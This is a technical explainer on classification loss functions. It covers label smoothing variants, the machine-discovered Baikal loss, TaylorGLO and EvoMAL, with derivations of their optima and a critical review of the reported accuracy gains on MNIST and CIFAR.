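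MaxSup's changed gradients could be a disadvantage when labels are wrong. If the network correctly recognises a mislabelled picture, MaxSup counts the prediction as an error and pushes the network towards the wrong label slightly harder than cross-entropy does. Ordinary label smoothing pushes slightly less hard than cross-entropy. When the network gives the wrong label a probability of $p = 0.01$, the pull is 0.90 instead of 0.99, and it stops once $p$ reaches 0.91, so the network can still fit the wrong label but with limited confidence. In *An Investigation of How Label Smoothing Affects Generalization*, Chen, Ziyin and colleagues (2020) identify partly mislabelled training data as a setting in which label smoothing provably helps, and their theory predicts a single best value of $\alpha$.

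### Label Smoothing++

A different repair keeps the limit on confidence but drops the requirement that all wrong classes be equally likely. In Label Smoothing++, Chhabra and colleagues give the correct class a fixed target of $1-\alpha$ and let training decide how to divide the rest:

$$t = (1-\alpha)\,y + \alpha\, C_y$$

Here $C_y$ is a learned distribution over the $K-1$ wrong classes, shared by all examples with label $y$. The negative gradient of the loss with respect to the correct logit is $1 - \alpha - p$, so the best output with $\alpha = 0.1$ is $p = 0.9$ for any number of classes. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the learned targets for dogs gave extra probability to cats.

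If training adjusted both the network and $C_y$ to minimise the standard cross-entropy, it could lower the loss by putting all of $\alpha$ on one wrong class. Chhabra and colleagues therefore update the network with the cross-entropy from target to prediction, and $C_y$ with the cross-entropy from prediction to target. On CIFAR-100 this gave 79.3% accuracy, against 79.0% when they used the standard cross-entropy for both.

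The reported gains on CIFAR-100 are larger. An 18-layer network scored 75.9% with one-hot labels, 77.3% with label smoothing and 79.3% with Label Smoothing++. But for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, Chhabra and colleagues took the competing methods' results from earlier papers, so differences in training could account for part of the gain. Where they ran every method themselves, the advantage over label smoothing was usually smaller. Label Smoothing++ scored 81.2% against 80.7% on CIFAR-10, and 85.1% against 84.6% with ResNet-50 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Teachers trained with Label Smoothing++ produced the best students in all seven distillation tests, though in one test the lead over label smoothing was only 0.01 points.

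## The Baikal loss, which rises again near the correct answer

A computer search found the Baikal loss by looking only for high accuracy after a short training run. Baikal nevertheless limits confidence far more severely than label smoothing and the confidence penalty, which researchers designed to make networks less certain. With ten classes, it is lowest when the correct class has a probability of about 0.32. *Improved Training Speed, Accuracy, and Data Utilization Through Loss Function Optimization* (Gonzalez and Miikkulainen, 2019) reports that Baikal beat cross-entropy on two image benchmarks and attributes this to implicit regularisation. The accuracy gain on MNIST is well measured, but the experiments don't rule out other explanations, including a larger effective learning rate.

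### How the search worked

The search treats a loss as an expression tree. The leaves are a class's label $y_k$, its predicted probability $p_k$, and the constants 1 and −1. The inner nodes are addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, logarithm, square and square root. Cross-entropy, for instance, multiplies $y_k$ by $\log p_k$. The loss is the tree's value averaged over the classes.

A genetic algorithm starts with 80 small random trees and improves them over many generations. Each generation keeps the six best trees unchanged. The algorithm creates the rest from parent trees, usually by swapping random branches between two of them, and higher-scoring trees are more likely to be parents. It also occasionally changes single nodes at random.

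To score a tree, Gonzalez and Miikkulainen trained a small convolutional network on MNIST for 2,000 steps with the loss the tree represented, then measured its accuracy on 5,000 validation images. Trees that ignored the label or the prediction scored zero, as did those that made training break down numerically. With batches of 100 images, 2,000 steps is fewer than four passes through the training set and a tenth of a full training run. The short runs saved time and were meant to favour losses that train networks quickly, so the search selected for training speed as well as accuracy on new images.

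A second stage used CMA-ES to tune the coefficients of a promising tree. CMA-ES draws random coefficient vectors from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the vectors that scored best. The score was again validation accuracy after a short training run.

Gonzalez (2020), in *Improving Deep Learning Through Loss-Function Evolution*, puts the total for both stages at 11,120 short training runs. Most candidates could not train a network at all, especially in early generations, and changing a single node often changed the loss drastically. The first stage can also give a low score to a tree that would be good with the right coefficients, because it sets every coefficient to 1. Gonzalez concedes that the process involves "a lot of serendipity". Baikal itself came from a single run of the search. When Gonzalez later allowed trees to also include the raw logits,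 the search found a loss called FastLogit, which learned faster than Baikal and reached a similar final accuracy.

### The formula and its best output

The winning expression was $\log p_k - y_k/p_k$, which gives the loss

$$L_{\text{Baikal}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Bigl(\log p_k - \frac{y_k}{p_k}\Bigr) = \frac{1}{K}\Bigl(\frac{1}{p} - \sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k\Bigr)$$

The term $1/p$ falls as the predicted probability of the correct class rises. The logarithm applies to every class because, unlike in cross-entropy, it is not multiplied by the label. It therefore adds a very large amount to the loss when any probability approaches zero. As the probability of the correct class approaches one, all the others approach zero, so the loss goes to infinity.

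Suppose there are ten classes and the network assigns equal probability to the wrong ones. A correct prediction with $p = 0.9$ has a loss of 4.17, which is higher than the 3.30 for a uniform guess. The lowest possible loss is 2.75. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen named the function after Lake Baikal because the loss surface, plotted for two classes, resembles the lake bed.

They read the optimum off a plot for two classes, where it lies near $p = 0.71$. The paper has no general formula, but the derivative supplies one. Leaving out the factor $1/K$, which does not move the optimum, the term $1/p$ contributes $(1-p)/p$ to the pull on the correct logit, and the logarithms contribute $1 - Kp$. Adding them gives

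$$\text{pull} = \frac{1}{p} - Kp$$

which is zero at $p = 1/\sqrt{K}$. For two classes this is 0.71, in agreement with the plot. For ten classes it is 0.32, with 0.076 left for each wrong class. The two-class value therefore does not describe the networks in the experiments, since MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes.

The tuned version, BaikalCMA, has one coefficient for each of the six nodes in the expression:

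$$L_{\text{BaikalCMA}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_0\Bigl(c_1 \log(c_2\, p_k) - c_3\,\frac{c_4\, y_k}{c_5\, p_k}\Bigr)$$

The search settled on 2.7279 for $c_0$, 0.9863 for $c_1$ and 1.5352 for $c_2$. In a shorter workshop version of the paper, Gonzalez and Miikkulainen merge the other three coefficients into a single factor of 1.8158 on $y_k/p_k$. The loss simplifies further, because $c_2$ only adds a constant and $c_0$ multiplies everything:

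$$L_{\text{BaikalCMA}} = \frac{1}{K}\Bigl(\frac{4.95}{p} - 2.69\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k\Bigr) + \text{constant}$$

So the six coefficients amount to two choices, the overall size of the loss and the balance between its two terms. The new balance moves the optimum to 0.77 for two classes, which again matches the plot, and to 0.39 for ten.

The next table extends both optima to more classes. It also gives the correct logit's lead over the others at Baikal's optimum, $\log(\sqrt{K}+1)$, and the smoothing strength that would give label smoothing the same optimum, $\alpha = \sqrt{K}/(\sqrt{K}+1)$.

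| Classes | Best $p$, Baikal | Best $p$, BaikalCMA | Lead of the correct logit, Baikal | Matching $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 1.4 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 2.4 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 3.5 | 0.97 |

Practitioners usually set $\alpha$ to about 0.1, which for ten classes gives a lead of 4.5. The lead that minimises the Baikal loss is less than a third of that. A low best $p$ doesn't necessarily make the network less accurate, because the network predicts whichever class has the largest probability. But the optimum changes a great deal with the number of classes, and Gonzalez and Miikkulainen tested Baikal only with ten.

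### What Baikal is in terms of logits

Plotted against the probability, a loss that falls and then rises looks strange, and Gonzalez and Miikkulainen call the shape counterintuitive. Written in logits, it is a sum of two familiar parts. The first part uses the identity

$$\frac{1}{p} = 1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-(z_y - z_j)}$$

Apart from the constant 1, this is the sum-exponential loss, a multiclass version of the exponential loss used in AdaBoost. *Top-$k$ Classification and Cardinality-Aware Prediction* (2024) places it in the same family as cross-entropy. If $t$ is the sum on the right, the sum-exponential loss is $t$ and cross-entropy is $\log(1+t)$.

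The second part, $-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k$, is exactly the term that label smoothing adds to cross-entropy to keep predictions close to uniform. In full, with $\bar{z}$ for the average logit,

$$L_{\text{Baikal}} = \frac{1}{K}\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j\neq y} e^{z_j - z_y}\Bigr) + \log\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j} - \bar{z}$$

Each piece is convex in the logits, so the whole loss is convex and has one valley. Label smoothing has the same shape and would also fall and then rise if plotted against $p$.

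The two losses differ mainly in how they treat badly fitted examples. The table gives the pull on the correct logit for ten classes. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen put a factor $1/K$ in front of both losses. Most software leaves it out of cross-entropy, so the table shows cross-entropy with and without it. The Baikal rows include it.

| Loss | $p = 0.01$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
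| Cross-entropy, usual form | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Cross-entropy with $1/K$ | 0.099 | 0.090 | 0.070 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Label smoothing, $\alpha = 0.76$ | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.016 | −0.18 | −0.58 |
| Baikal | 10 | 0.90 | 0.033 | −0.30 | −0.79 |
| BaikalCMA | 49 | 4.5 | 0.62 | −0.58 | −2.1 |

At $p = 0.01$, Baikal pulls ten times as hard as ordinary cross-entropy, whereas generalised cross-entropy would pull much less. Baikal should therefore be a poor choice when many labels are wrong, though less so than the first column suggests, because it also keeps probabilities from becoming that small. A network at Baikal's optimum for the true class gives a wrong label $p = 0.076$, where the pull is 1.2, still more than cross-entropy's 0.92 and five times the pull of the matching label smoothing. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen did not test noisy labels.

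When identical inputs have different labels, Baikal still ranks the classes correctly. For two classes with an 80:20 split, however, the output that minimises the loss gives the more common class a probability of 0.61 instead of 0.8. Focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ distorts this probability about as much.

### The output histograms

Gonzalez and Miikkulainen trained one network with BaikalCMA and another with cross-entropy, each for 15,000 steps on MNIST, and plotted histograms of their outputs on the test images. The cross-entropy network's outputs clustered near 0 and 1. The BaikalCMA network's outputs also formed two peaks, but these were wider and further from 0 and 1.

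The formula predicts this. If the network reached the optimum on every image, the correct class would have a probability of 0.39 and each wrong class 0.07. But Gonzalez and Miikkulainen compare the histogram with their plot of the two-class loss, whose minimum is at 0.77. This is misleading for a ten-class network, even though both versions of the loss move outputs away from the extremes.

They also describe the histogram as nearly identical to one that Pereyra and colleagues published for the confidence penalty on MNIST. The two losses do have similar optima there, since the best-performing confidence penalty was lowest at $p = 0.48$. However, Gonzalez and Miikkulainen did not train their own network with the confidence penalty. The similar histograms show that the two methods affect confidence similarly, but not that they affect accuracy similarly or that Baikal works better.

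Lower confidence is also not the same as less overfitting. Baikal would score very badly on the usual measures of confidence. A network that classified 99.3% of the test images correctly but always gave its chosen class a probability of 0.32 would have a calibration error of about 68 percentage points. Its test loss would be at least 1.15, since $-\log 0.32$ is the loss on each correct prediction. Temperature scaling with a $T$ below 1 could correct much of this. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen report neither calibration error nor test loss, so their case rests on accuracy.

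### Accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The MNIST network had two convolutional layers, a layer of 1,024 units with 40% dropout, and an output layer. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen trained it ten times with each loss, using plain gradient descent on batches of 100 images with a learning rate of 0.01. A full run took 20,000 steps, or about 36 passes through the 55,000 training images.

| Loss | Validation accuracy after 2,000 steps | Mean test accuracy after 20,000 steps | Range over ten runs |
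|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 97.00% | 98.99% | 98.94–99.05% |
| Baikal | 98.38% | 99.33% | 99.24–99.41% |
| BaikalCMA | 99.02% | 99.47% | 99.41–99.56% |

On the 10,000 test images, the average number of mistakes fell from 101 to 67 and then to 53. Every Baikal run beat every cross-entropy run, so chance variation between training runs cannot explain the difference. But all ten Baikal runs used the one loss the search happened to find, so they do not show how often a new search would find one as good.

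Gonzalez and Miikkulainen then trained on smaller portions of MNIST, down to 5% of the training set, or 2,750 images. They trained five networks per loss and size, each for 20,000 steps. The advantage of both Baikal losses over cross-entropy grew as the training set shrank. BaikalCMA also outperformed Baikal at every size, but its advantage over Baikal grew much less.

Finally, they tried Baikal unchanged on CIFAR-10. They trained a small network modelled on AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, using random crops, flips, changes of brightness and contrast, and a weight penalty of 0.004. In 18 separate tests with different training times, Baikal did better than cross-entropy at every training time, most clearly when training was short. They report no significance test for CIFAR-10.

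### Does Baikal reduce overfitting?

The results on smaller training sets are the best evidence that Baikal reduces overfitting. With 2,750 images, 20,000 steps amount to more than 700 passes over the data, so cross-entropy had plenty of time to fit the training set. Slow learning is therefore less likely to explain cross-entropy's lower accuracy here than it is on the full set. If Baikal limits overfitting, its advantage should indeed grow when data are scarce.

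But the comparison at the smallest size is flawed. Cross-entropy training often failed numerically, and Gonzalez and Miikkulainen repeated it until they had five complete networks. The cross-entropy average therefore excludes the failed runs, whereas no Baikal run failed. They also report no training accuracy for any experiment, so the generalisation gap is unknown, and we cannot tell whether Baikal fitted the training images less closely or fitted them just as closely and generalised better.

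The CIFAR-10 results fit the explanation less well. Overfitting normally gets worse as training continues, so a loss that prevents it should have a larger advantage in long runs. But Baikal's advantage was largest in short runs, as we would expect if it made networks learn faster.

Gonzalez and Miikkulainen also argue that Baikal complements other regularisers, because the MNIST networks already used dropout and the CIFAR-10 networks a weight penalty. The results show that changing the loss still helped networks with these regularisers, but the benefit may not have been regularisation, since better optimisation would also improve a network with dropout. Testing how the methods interact would require training with and without each regulariser, and retuning its strength for each loss.

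In their 2020 paper, Gonzalez and Miikkulainen also argue on theoretical grounds that training with Baikal pushes a network away from zero training error. This fits with the loss being infinite when the network is certain, but a network can label every training image correctly without being certain.

### A possible learning-rate effect

Multiplying a loss by ten has the same effect on plain gradient descent as multiplying the learning rate by ten. An untrained ten-class network gives each class a probability of about 0.1. With the losses as Gonzalez and Miikkulainen write them, Baikal's pull at that point is 0.90, cross-entropy's is 0.090, and BaikalCMA's is 4.5, about 50 times cross-entropy's. The experiments used the same learning rate for all three losses, so the networks may have differed as much in how fast they learned as in where their losses are lowest.

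BaikalCMA's extra speed may also come partly from a higher effective learning rate. The coefficient $c_0$ multiplies the whole loss, so the second stage of the search could raise the effective learning rate by increasing $c_0$. Losses were scored after 2,000 steps, which favoured this change. Gonzalez gives BaikalCMA's steeper slope as a likely reason for its success and notes that larger gradients can speed up training. After 2,000 steps, BaikalCMA had a validation accuracy of 99.02%, about the same as the 98.99% test accuracy that cross-entropy reached after 20,000 steps.

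The code may not have matched the formulas. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen used TensorFlow, a machine-learning library whose tutorial program *cnn_mnist.py* (2016) builds a network with the same layers, dropout, batch size and number of steps as theirs. The tutorial uses the library's built-in cross-entropy, which has no factor $1/K$. If they did the same, Baikal and cross-entropy started with identical gradients, since both pulls would be 0.90 and the gradients on the wrong logits would match too. BaikalCMA's pull would still have been five times larger.

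The numerical breakdowns suggest a hand-written cross-entropy instead. Such a function computes $y_k \log p_k$ for every class, which gives zero times minus infinity once the probability of a wrong class rounds to zero. A later version of the tutorial, notebook.community's *Build a Convolutional Neural Network using Estimators*, points out that the built-in function avoids this. Baikal keeps every probability well above zero, so it would rarely have the problem. However, breakdowns can have other causes, so this does not settle which version the experiments used.

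The evidence for faster learning is uncertain. Gonzalez's thesis reports two different validation accuracies for cross-entropy on MNIST after 2,000 steps, 97.00% in the chapter on Baikal and 99.03%, averaged over ten runs, in the next chapter. The second figure is higher than Baikal's 98.38% and about the same as BaikalCMA's 99.02%. Both chapters report a test accuracy of 98.99% for cross-entropy after full training, so Baikal's final advantage does not depend on which validation figure is right.

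A higher learning rate could raise final accuracy too. Training with cross-entropy keeps widening the margin long after a network has fitted its training set, and larger steps widen it more in the same number of updates. On CIFAR-10, the scale of the loss also affects the relative strength of the weight penalty. If cross-entropy included the factor $1/K$, the same penalty of 0.004 was stronger relative to cross-entropy than to Baikal.

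Training with cross-entropy at several learning rates would test this explanation. Gonzalez ran such a check on CIFAR-10 for losses from a later search method. Learning rates above the standard 0.01 raised the accuracy of cross-entropy slightly, but much less than the new loss did, and most of those runs failed. This makes a pure learning-rate effect less likely for those losses, but it is weak evidence about Baikal on MNIST, where the network and the loss were both different. Label smoothing with $\alpha = 0.76$ would also be a useful comparison, because it has the same best output as Baikal without the exponential term. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen report neither experiment for Baikal.

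### Evidence from other groups

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the Baikal results, but other researchers have tested one of the loss's two parts alone. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) compares this part, the sum-exponential loss, with cross-entropy over three runs each. The exponential loss reached 87.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 57.9% on CIFAR-100, while cross-entropy reached 92.6% and 70.9%. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) presents the same comparison and links the ranking to the minimizability gap, which is larger for the exponential loss. This gap is the amount by which the best single model falls short of choosing the best output for each input separately.

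The exponential term is therefore unlikely to explain Baikal's accuracy. If the gain comes from the shape of the loss, the uniform term is the more likely cause, either by itself or because it limits the effect of the exponential term. Baikal would then help largely for the same reason that very strong label smoothing does.

Other groups have searched for losses automatically. *Learning Symbolic Model-Agnostic Loss Functions via Meta-Learning* (2022) also evolves expression trees, and reports that the resulting losses consistently outperform handcrafted ones. This result supports the general method, but not Baikal or its explanation.

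Morgan and Hougen (2024), in *Neural Loss Function Evolution for Large-Scale Image Classifier Convolutional Neural Networks*, suggest that a loss chosen on a small network may not suit a large one. They took the 30 best losses from a search on a small network and used each to train EfficientNetV2-Small, which has 20 million parameters. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.18, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One of their losses beat cross-entropy on a three-layer network, with 58.8% accuracy against 58.5% over 30 runs, but lost on the large one, with 94.5% against 95.8%. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen chose Baikal on a small network and tested its transfer only to another simple network.

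Morgan and Hougen's search space included all the operations needed to build Baikal. The three losses they selected after testing candidates on the large network have their optimum at $p = 0.99998$ in the two-class case, compared with 0.71 for Baikal. This is only weak evidence against Baikal, because they tried about 2,000 of at least ten billion possible combinations and may never have tested Baikal. In a follow-up, *Evolving Loss Functions for Specific Image Augmentation Techniques* (2024), some evolved losses did extremely well on the dataset used for the search and extremely poorly on others.

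## Later machine-found losses and their relation to label smoothing

Baikal came from a search over expression trees, where changing a single node can make a good loss useless. Later searches represented losses in forms that are easier to adjust, and several again found losses that discourage further confidence before a prediction becomes certain. The researchers compare some of these losses to label smoothing, but sometimes the two are similar only in the direction of their effect on confidence. The gains over cross-entropy shrink when cross-entropy is carefully tuned.

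### TaylorGLO: a loss with eight coefficients

Gonzalez and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Optimizing Loss Functions Through Multivariate Taylor Polynomial Parameterization*, replaced the trees with a polynomial. Their method, TaylorGLO, measures the label and the prediction from an adjustable centre, $v_k = y_k - c_0$ and $u_k = p_k - c_1$, and combines them in terms of up to third order:

$$L = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Bigl(c_2 u_k + c_3 u_k^2 + c_4 u_k^3 + c_5 v_k u_k + c_6 v_k u_k^2 + c_7 v_k^2 u_k\Bigr)$$

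A full third-order expansion has twelve coefficients. Four of them belong to terms without $p_k$, which cannot affect training, so eight remain.

CMA-ES, which also tuned Baikal's coefficients, starts with all eight polynomial coefficients at zero and searches for the values that give the best validation accuracy after a short training run. Small changes to the coefficients change the loss only slightly, and a polynomial never becomes infinite for probabilities between 0 and 1, so the search wastes less time on broken candidates. On MNIST it needed 448 short training runs, compared with 11,120 for BaikalCMA. Training with the best loss gave a test accuracy of 99.51%, compared with 99.47% for BaikalCMA and 98.99% for cross-entropy. In the two-class case, the best losses from later generations have a shallow minimum near $p = 0.8$.

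### Splitting the weight update

In their paper on regularisation, Gonzalez and Miikkulainen use the chain rule to separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the network. One step of gradient descent on a weight $w$ is

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\eta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k \frac{\partial p_k}{\partial w}, \qquad a_k = -K\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_k}$$

The derivative $\partial p_k / \partial w$ depends only on the network, while the factor $a_k$ depends on the loss. A positive factor pushes an output up and a negative one pushes it down. But the probabilities sum to one, so adding the same number to every factor doesn't change the gradient, and only the differences between factors affect training.

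If the wrong classes share the remaining probability equally, each has $q = (1-p)/(K-1)$, and the pull on the correct logit is

$$\text{pull} = \frac{p(1-p)}{K}\,(a_{\text{correct}} - a_{\text{wrong}})$$

The table gives the factors for three losses. Squared error here compares the softmax outputs with the label, as the Brier score does.

| Loss | $a_{\text{correct}}$ | $a_{\text{wrong}}$ | Pull |
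|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $2(1-p)$ | $-2q$ | $2p(1-p)^2/(K-1)$ |
| Cross-entropy | $1/p$ | $0$ | $(1-p)/K$ |
| Baikal | $1/p + 1/p^2$ | $1/q$ | $(1/p - Kp)/K$ |

In an untrained ten-class network, Baikal's factors are about 110 for the correct class and 10 for each wrong one. Both are positive, but the correct class gains because its factor is larger.

For a TaylorGLO loss with one-hot labels, $a_{\text{correct}}$ is a quadratic in $p$ and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ is a quadratic in $q$, with the same coefficient on the squared term. The two quadratics have five distinct coefficients, but only four matter because a constant shared by both has no effect. The loss's eight coefficients therefore determine only three numbers for shape and one for scale. As with BaikalCMA, the search can change the scale, which acts like a change of learning rate.

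### When a loss pushes away from certainty

Gonzalez and Miikkulainen first look at a network whose outputs already equal the one-hot labels, which they call zero training error. For squared error, every factor is then zero, so training stops. For cross-entropy, the factor for the correct class is still 1, so the bias towards certainty remains. For Baikal, let $p = 1 - \varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the correct factor approaches 2 while each wrong factor, $(K-1)/\varepsilon$, grows without limit, so the wrong outputs rise and $p$ falls. This is their proof that zero training error is not an attractor under Baikal.

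A second theorem covers every other value of $p$. It treats the logits as if training could adjust them directly, takes one step, and computes the change in $p$. With $s = p(1-p)(a_{\text{correct}} - a_{\text{wrong}})$, the change is

$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)\bigl(e^{s} - e^{-s/(K-1)}\bigr)}{p\,e^{s} + (1-p)\,e^{-s/(K-1)}}$$

An example therefore moves towards certainty when $a_{\text{correct}} > a_{\text{wrong}}$ and away from it when $a_{\text{correct}} < a_{\text{wrong}}$. For Baikal, the two factors are equal at $p = 1/\sqrt{K}$, the optimum found earlier. Above $p = 1/K$, moving towards the label lowers the output's entropy and moving away raises it.

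The published formula differs from this one when there are more than two classes, because a minus sign in the derivation turns into a plus. The error matters for the TaylorGLO loss that Gonzalez and Miikkulainen analyse in most detail, which their search found for AllCNN-C, a purely convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Its factors are

$$a_{\text{correct}} = -372.47 - 131.47\,p - 11.22\,p^2, \qquad a_{\text{wrong}} = -373.92 - 130.26\,q - 11.22\,q^2$$

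At $p = 0.1$ these are about $-385.7$ and $-387.1$. Their difference of 1.3 raises the correct logit by 0.12 in the theorem's single step. The sign error also spuriously lowers every wrong logit by about 62.

Gonzalez and Miikkulainen used the published formula to plot how strongly this loss pulled individual training images towards their labels. They report a very strong pull early in training, then a push away for most images. The early pull is probably an artefact of the sign error, but the later push is real. With the correct formula, the two factors are equal at $p \approx 0.109$, barely above the 0.1 that a uniform guess gives. This is a far stricter limit than Baikal's 0.32. The best MNIST loss is much milder, with an optimum of about 0.67 for ten classes.

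### Writing label smoothing into the polynomial

Their third theorem states that any TaylorGLO loss trained with label smoothing is equivalent to another TaylorGLO loss trained without it. Smoothed labels still take only two values, one for the correct class and one for the rest, so new coefficients can produce the same factors without smoothing.

Squared error is a TaylorGLO loss and gives a simple example. With smoothed labels its factor is

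$$a_k = 2\Bigl((1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K} - p_k\Bigr)$$

The term $\alpha/K$ is the same for every class and has no effect. Smoothing therefore just multiplies the weight on the label by $1-\alpha$. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the optimum falls from 1 to 0.91, as it does for cross-entropy with the same smoothing.

The theorem does not make TaylorGLO a generalisation of ordinary label smoothing, because cross-entropy contains a logarithm, which a cubic polynomial can only approximate, and the approximation is worst near $p = 0$. The theorem also does not show that the search used this option, and the AllCNN-C loss has a much lower optimum than the usual smoothing strengths would give.

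### CIFAR-10 accuracy, with and without Cutout

The preprint compares TaylorGLO with cross-entropy in eight settings on CIFAR-10, three of which use Cutout, which blanks out part of each training image. The later paper on regularisation compares the two losses on two networks under adversarial attacks, which alter images slightly to cause mistakes. It reports that TaylorGLO was more accurate at every attack strength. Its table of ordinary test accuracies leaves out cross-entropy and shows the effect of a check that rejects candidate losses before training if their coefficients suggest that an untrained network would not learn. The table below combines the ordinary test accuracies from both papers, in per cent, averaged over ten networks.

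| Network | Cross-entropy | TaylorGLO | TaylorGLO with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 76.38 | 79.01 | 79.33 |
| PreResNet-20 | 91.53 | 91.69 | 91.64 |
| AllCNN-C | 89.65 | 92.71 | 92.90 |
| AllCNN-C with Cutout | 89.11 | 93.29 | 93.50 |
| Wide ResNet 16-8 | 95.28 | 95.58 | – |
| Wide ResNet 16-8 with Cutout | 95.82 | 96.18 | – |
| Wide ResNet 28-5 | 95.56 | 95.48 | – |
| Wide ResNet 28-5 with Cutout | 96.16 | 96.21 | – |

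Gonzalez and Miikkulainen conclude that TaylorGLO regularises differently from Cutout, because it still helps when combined with Cutout. The results for AllCNN-C and Wide ResNet 16-8 support this, but for Wide ResNet 28-5 the new losses made no significant difference with or without Cutout. Neither paper includes a network trained with label smoothing, so the accuracy figures cannot show whether the search found anything better than label smoothing.

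The gain from the check is also hard to interpret. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen recommend doubling the number of candidates per generation from 20 to 40 with it, so some of the improvement may come from the larger search. The check compares $a_{\text{correct}}$ with $K-1$ times $a_{\text{wrong}}$. Adding the same constant to $a_{\text{correct}}$ and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ can change the result of the check but has no effect on training.

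### EvoMAL and a better-tuned baseline

Raymond, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Efficient Local Search for Genetic Programming Based Loss Function Learning*, went back to expression trees but tuned their coefficients by gradient descent. Their method, EvoMAL, evolves 25 trees over 50 generations and puts an adjustable coefficient on every edge of each tree. To tune these coefficients, it trains a network for one step with the candidate loss, measures the updated network's cross-entropy, and differentiates it with respect to the coefficients. After 250 rounds of tuning, it scores the candidate by the network's error rate after 500 training steps.

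Their longer paper, *Learning Symbolic Model-Agnostic Loss Functions via Meta-Learning*, reports that the search takes about 1.7 days on one graphics processor for a residual network on CIFAR-10. The search method behind Baikal would have needed about 171 days. Filters that skip duplicate and unpromising candidates account for part of the time saved, because only about a quarter of each generation goes through the scoring run.

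The paper also tuned the learning rate and training length for cross-entropy. These are the mean test errors over five runs on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Network | Cross-entropy | TaylorGLO | EvoMAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 15.44 | 14.99 | 14.37 |
| VGG-16 | 7.71 | 7.00 | 6.87 |
| AllCNN-C | 7.61 | 7.35 | 6.97 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.58 | 5.46 | 5.28 |
| PreResNet | 6.61 | 6.60 | 6.55 |
| Wide ResNet | 5.48 | 4.93 | 4.84 |
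| SqueezeNet | 8.38 | 8.00 | 7.96 |

The tuning made a large difference for AllCNN-C. Its accuracy with cross-entropy was 92.4% here, compared with 89.65% in the TaylorGLO preprint, and TaylorGLO's advantage fell from 3.1 points to 0.3. The training set-ups differed in other ways too, but Raymond and colleagues conclude that earlier gains of up to five points probably came partly from implicit tuning of the training process.

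On CIFAR-100, EvoMAL barely beat cross-entropy with a wide residual network (22.8% error against 22.9%) and did worse with PyramidNet (26.6% against 25.3%). Raymond and colleagues also took the best of five losses found on CIFAR-10 for each network and reused it on CIFAR-100. EvoMAL's reused losses beat cross-entropy for five of seven networks, most clearly for ResNet-18 (23.3% against 24.7%). They did worse than cross-entropy for AlexNet and VGG-16, although they had clearly reduced error for both on CIFAR-10. The reused TaylorGLO loss for AllCNN-C gave an error of 41.9%, against 28.3% for cross-entropy. Raymond and colleagues suspect that some losses had overfitted to the dataset used in the search.

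### Learning rates and flat minima

To test the learning-rate explanation, Raymond and colleagues trained AllCNN-C on CIFAR-10 at a range of learning rates, with five runs of cross-entropy and five of EvoMAL at each. When the rate was too low, EvoMAL had an artificially large advantage, because the learned loss made up for the small steps. When the rate was too high, some EvoMAL runs failed. Near the best rate, EvoMAL still gave consistently lower error than cross-entropy, so the learning rate explains only part of its advantage. This is better evidence than any learning-rate check on Baikal, though it covers only one network and one dataset.

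Another explanation is that the new losses lead training to flatter minima, where small changes to the weights do little harm. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen found a flatter minimum for AllCNN-C trained with TaylorGLO. Raymond and colleagues found the same for AllCNN-C trained with EvoMAL, but sharper minima than with cross-entropy for AlexNet. EvoMAL improved the accuracy of both networks, so flatness cannot be the general explanation.

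### Absolute cross-entropy

The classification losses that EvoMAL found fall into three groups. Some are variants of cross-entropy, some resemble focal loss, and some rise again as $p$ approaches 1. Raymond (2024), in *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks*, studies a loss of the third kind, which he calls absolute cross-entropy:

$$L = \varphi_0\,\bigl|\log(\varphi_1\, p)\bigr|$$

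The constant $\varphi_0$ only sets the scale. With $\varphi_1 = 1$ the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, while with $\varphi_1 = 1.1$ it reaches zero at $p = 1/1.1 = 0.91$ and then rises. Raymond compares it with label smoothing at the start of training, where both losses push the correct output up, and close to certainty, where both push it down. He calls this equivalent behaviour and concludes that EvoMAL discovered label smoothing from the data, though he notes that the two losses differ at intermediate points.

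Comparing the pulls on the correct logit shows how closely the losses resemble each other. The table assumes ten classes, $\alpha = 0.1$, $\varphi_0 = 1$ and $\varphi_1 = 1.1$.

| $p$ | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Absolute cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.050 | −0.040 | −0.050 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | −0.080 | −0.010 |
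| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | −0.090 | −0.0001 |

Until $p$, the predicted probability of the correct class, reaches the optimum, absolute cross-entropy has the same gradient as cross-entropy with respect to the correct-class logit. Past the optimum, the gradient has the same size but the opposite sign, so it pushes $p$ back down. Label smoothing also pushes $p$ down near 1, but its push is strongest there, while that of absolute cross-entropy fades.

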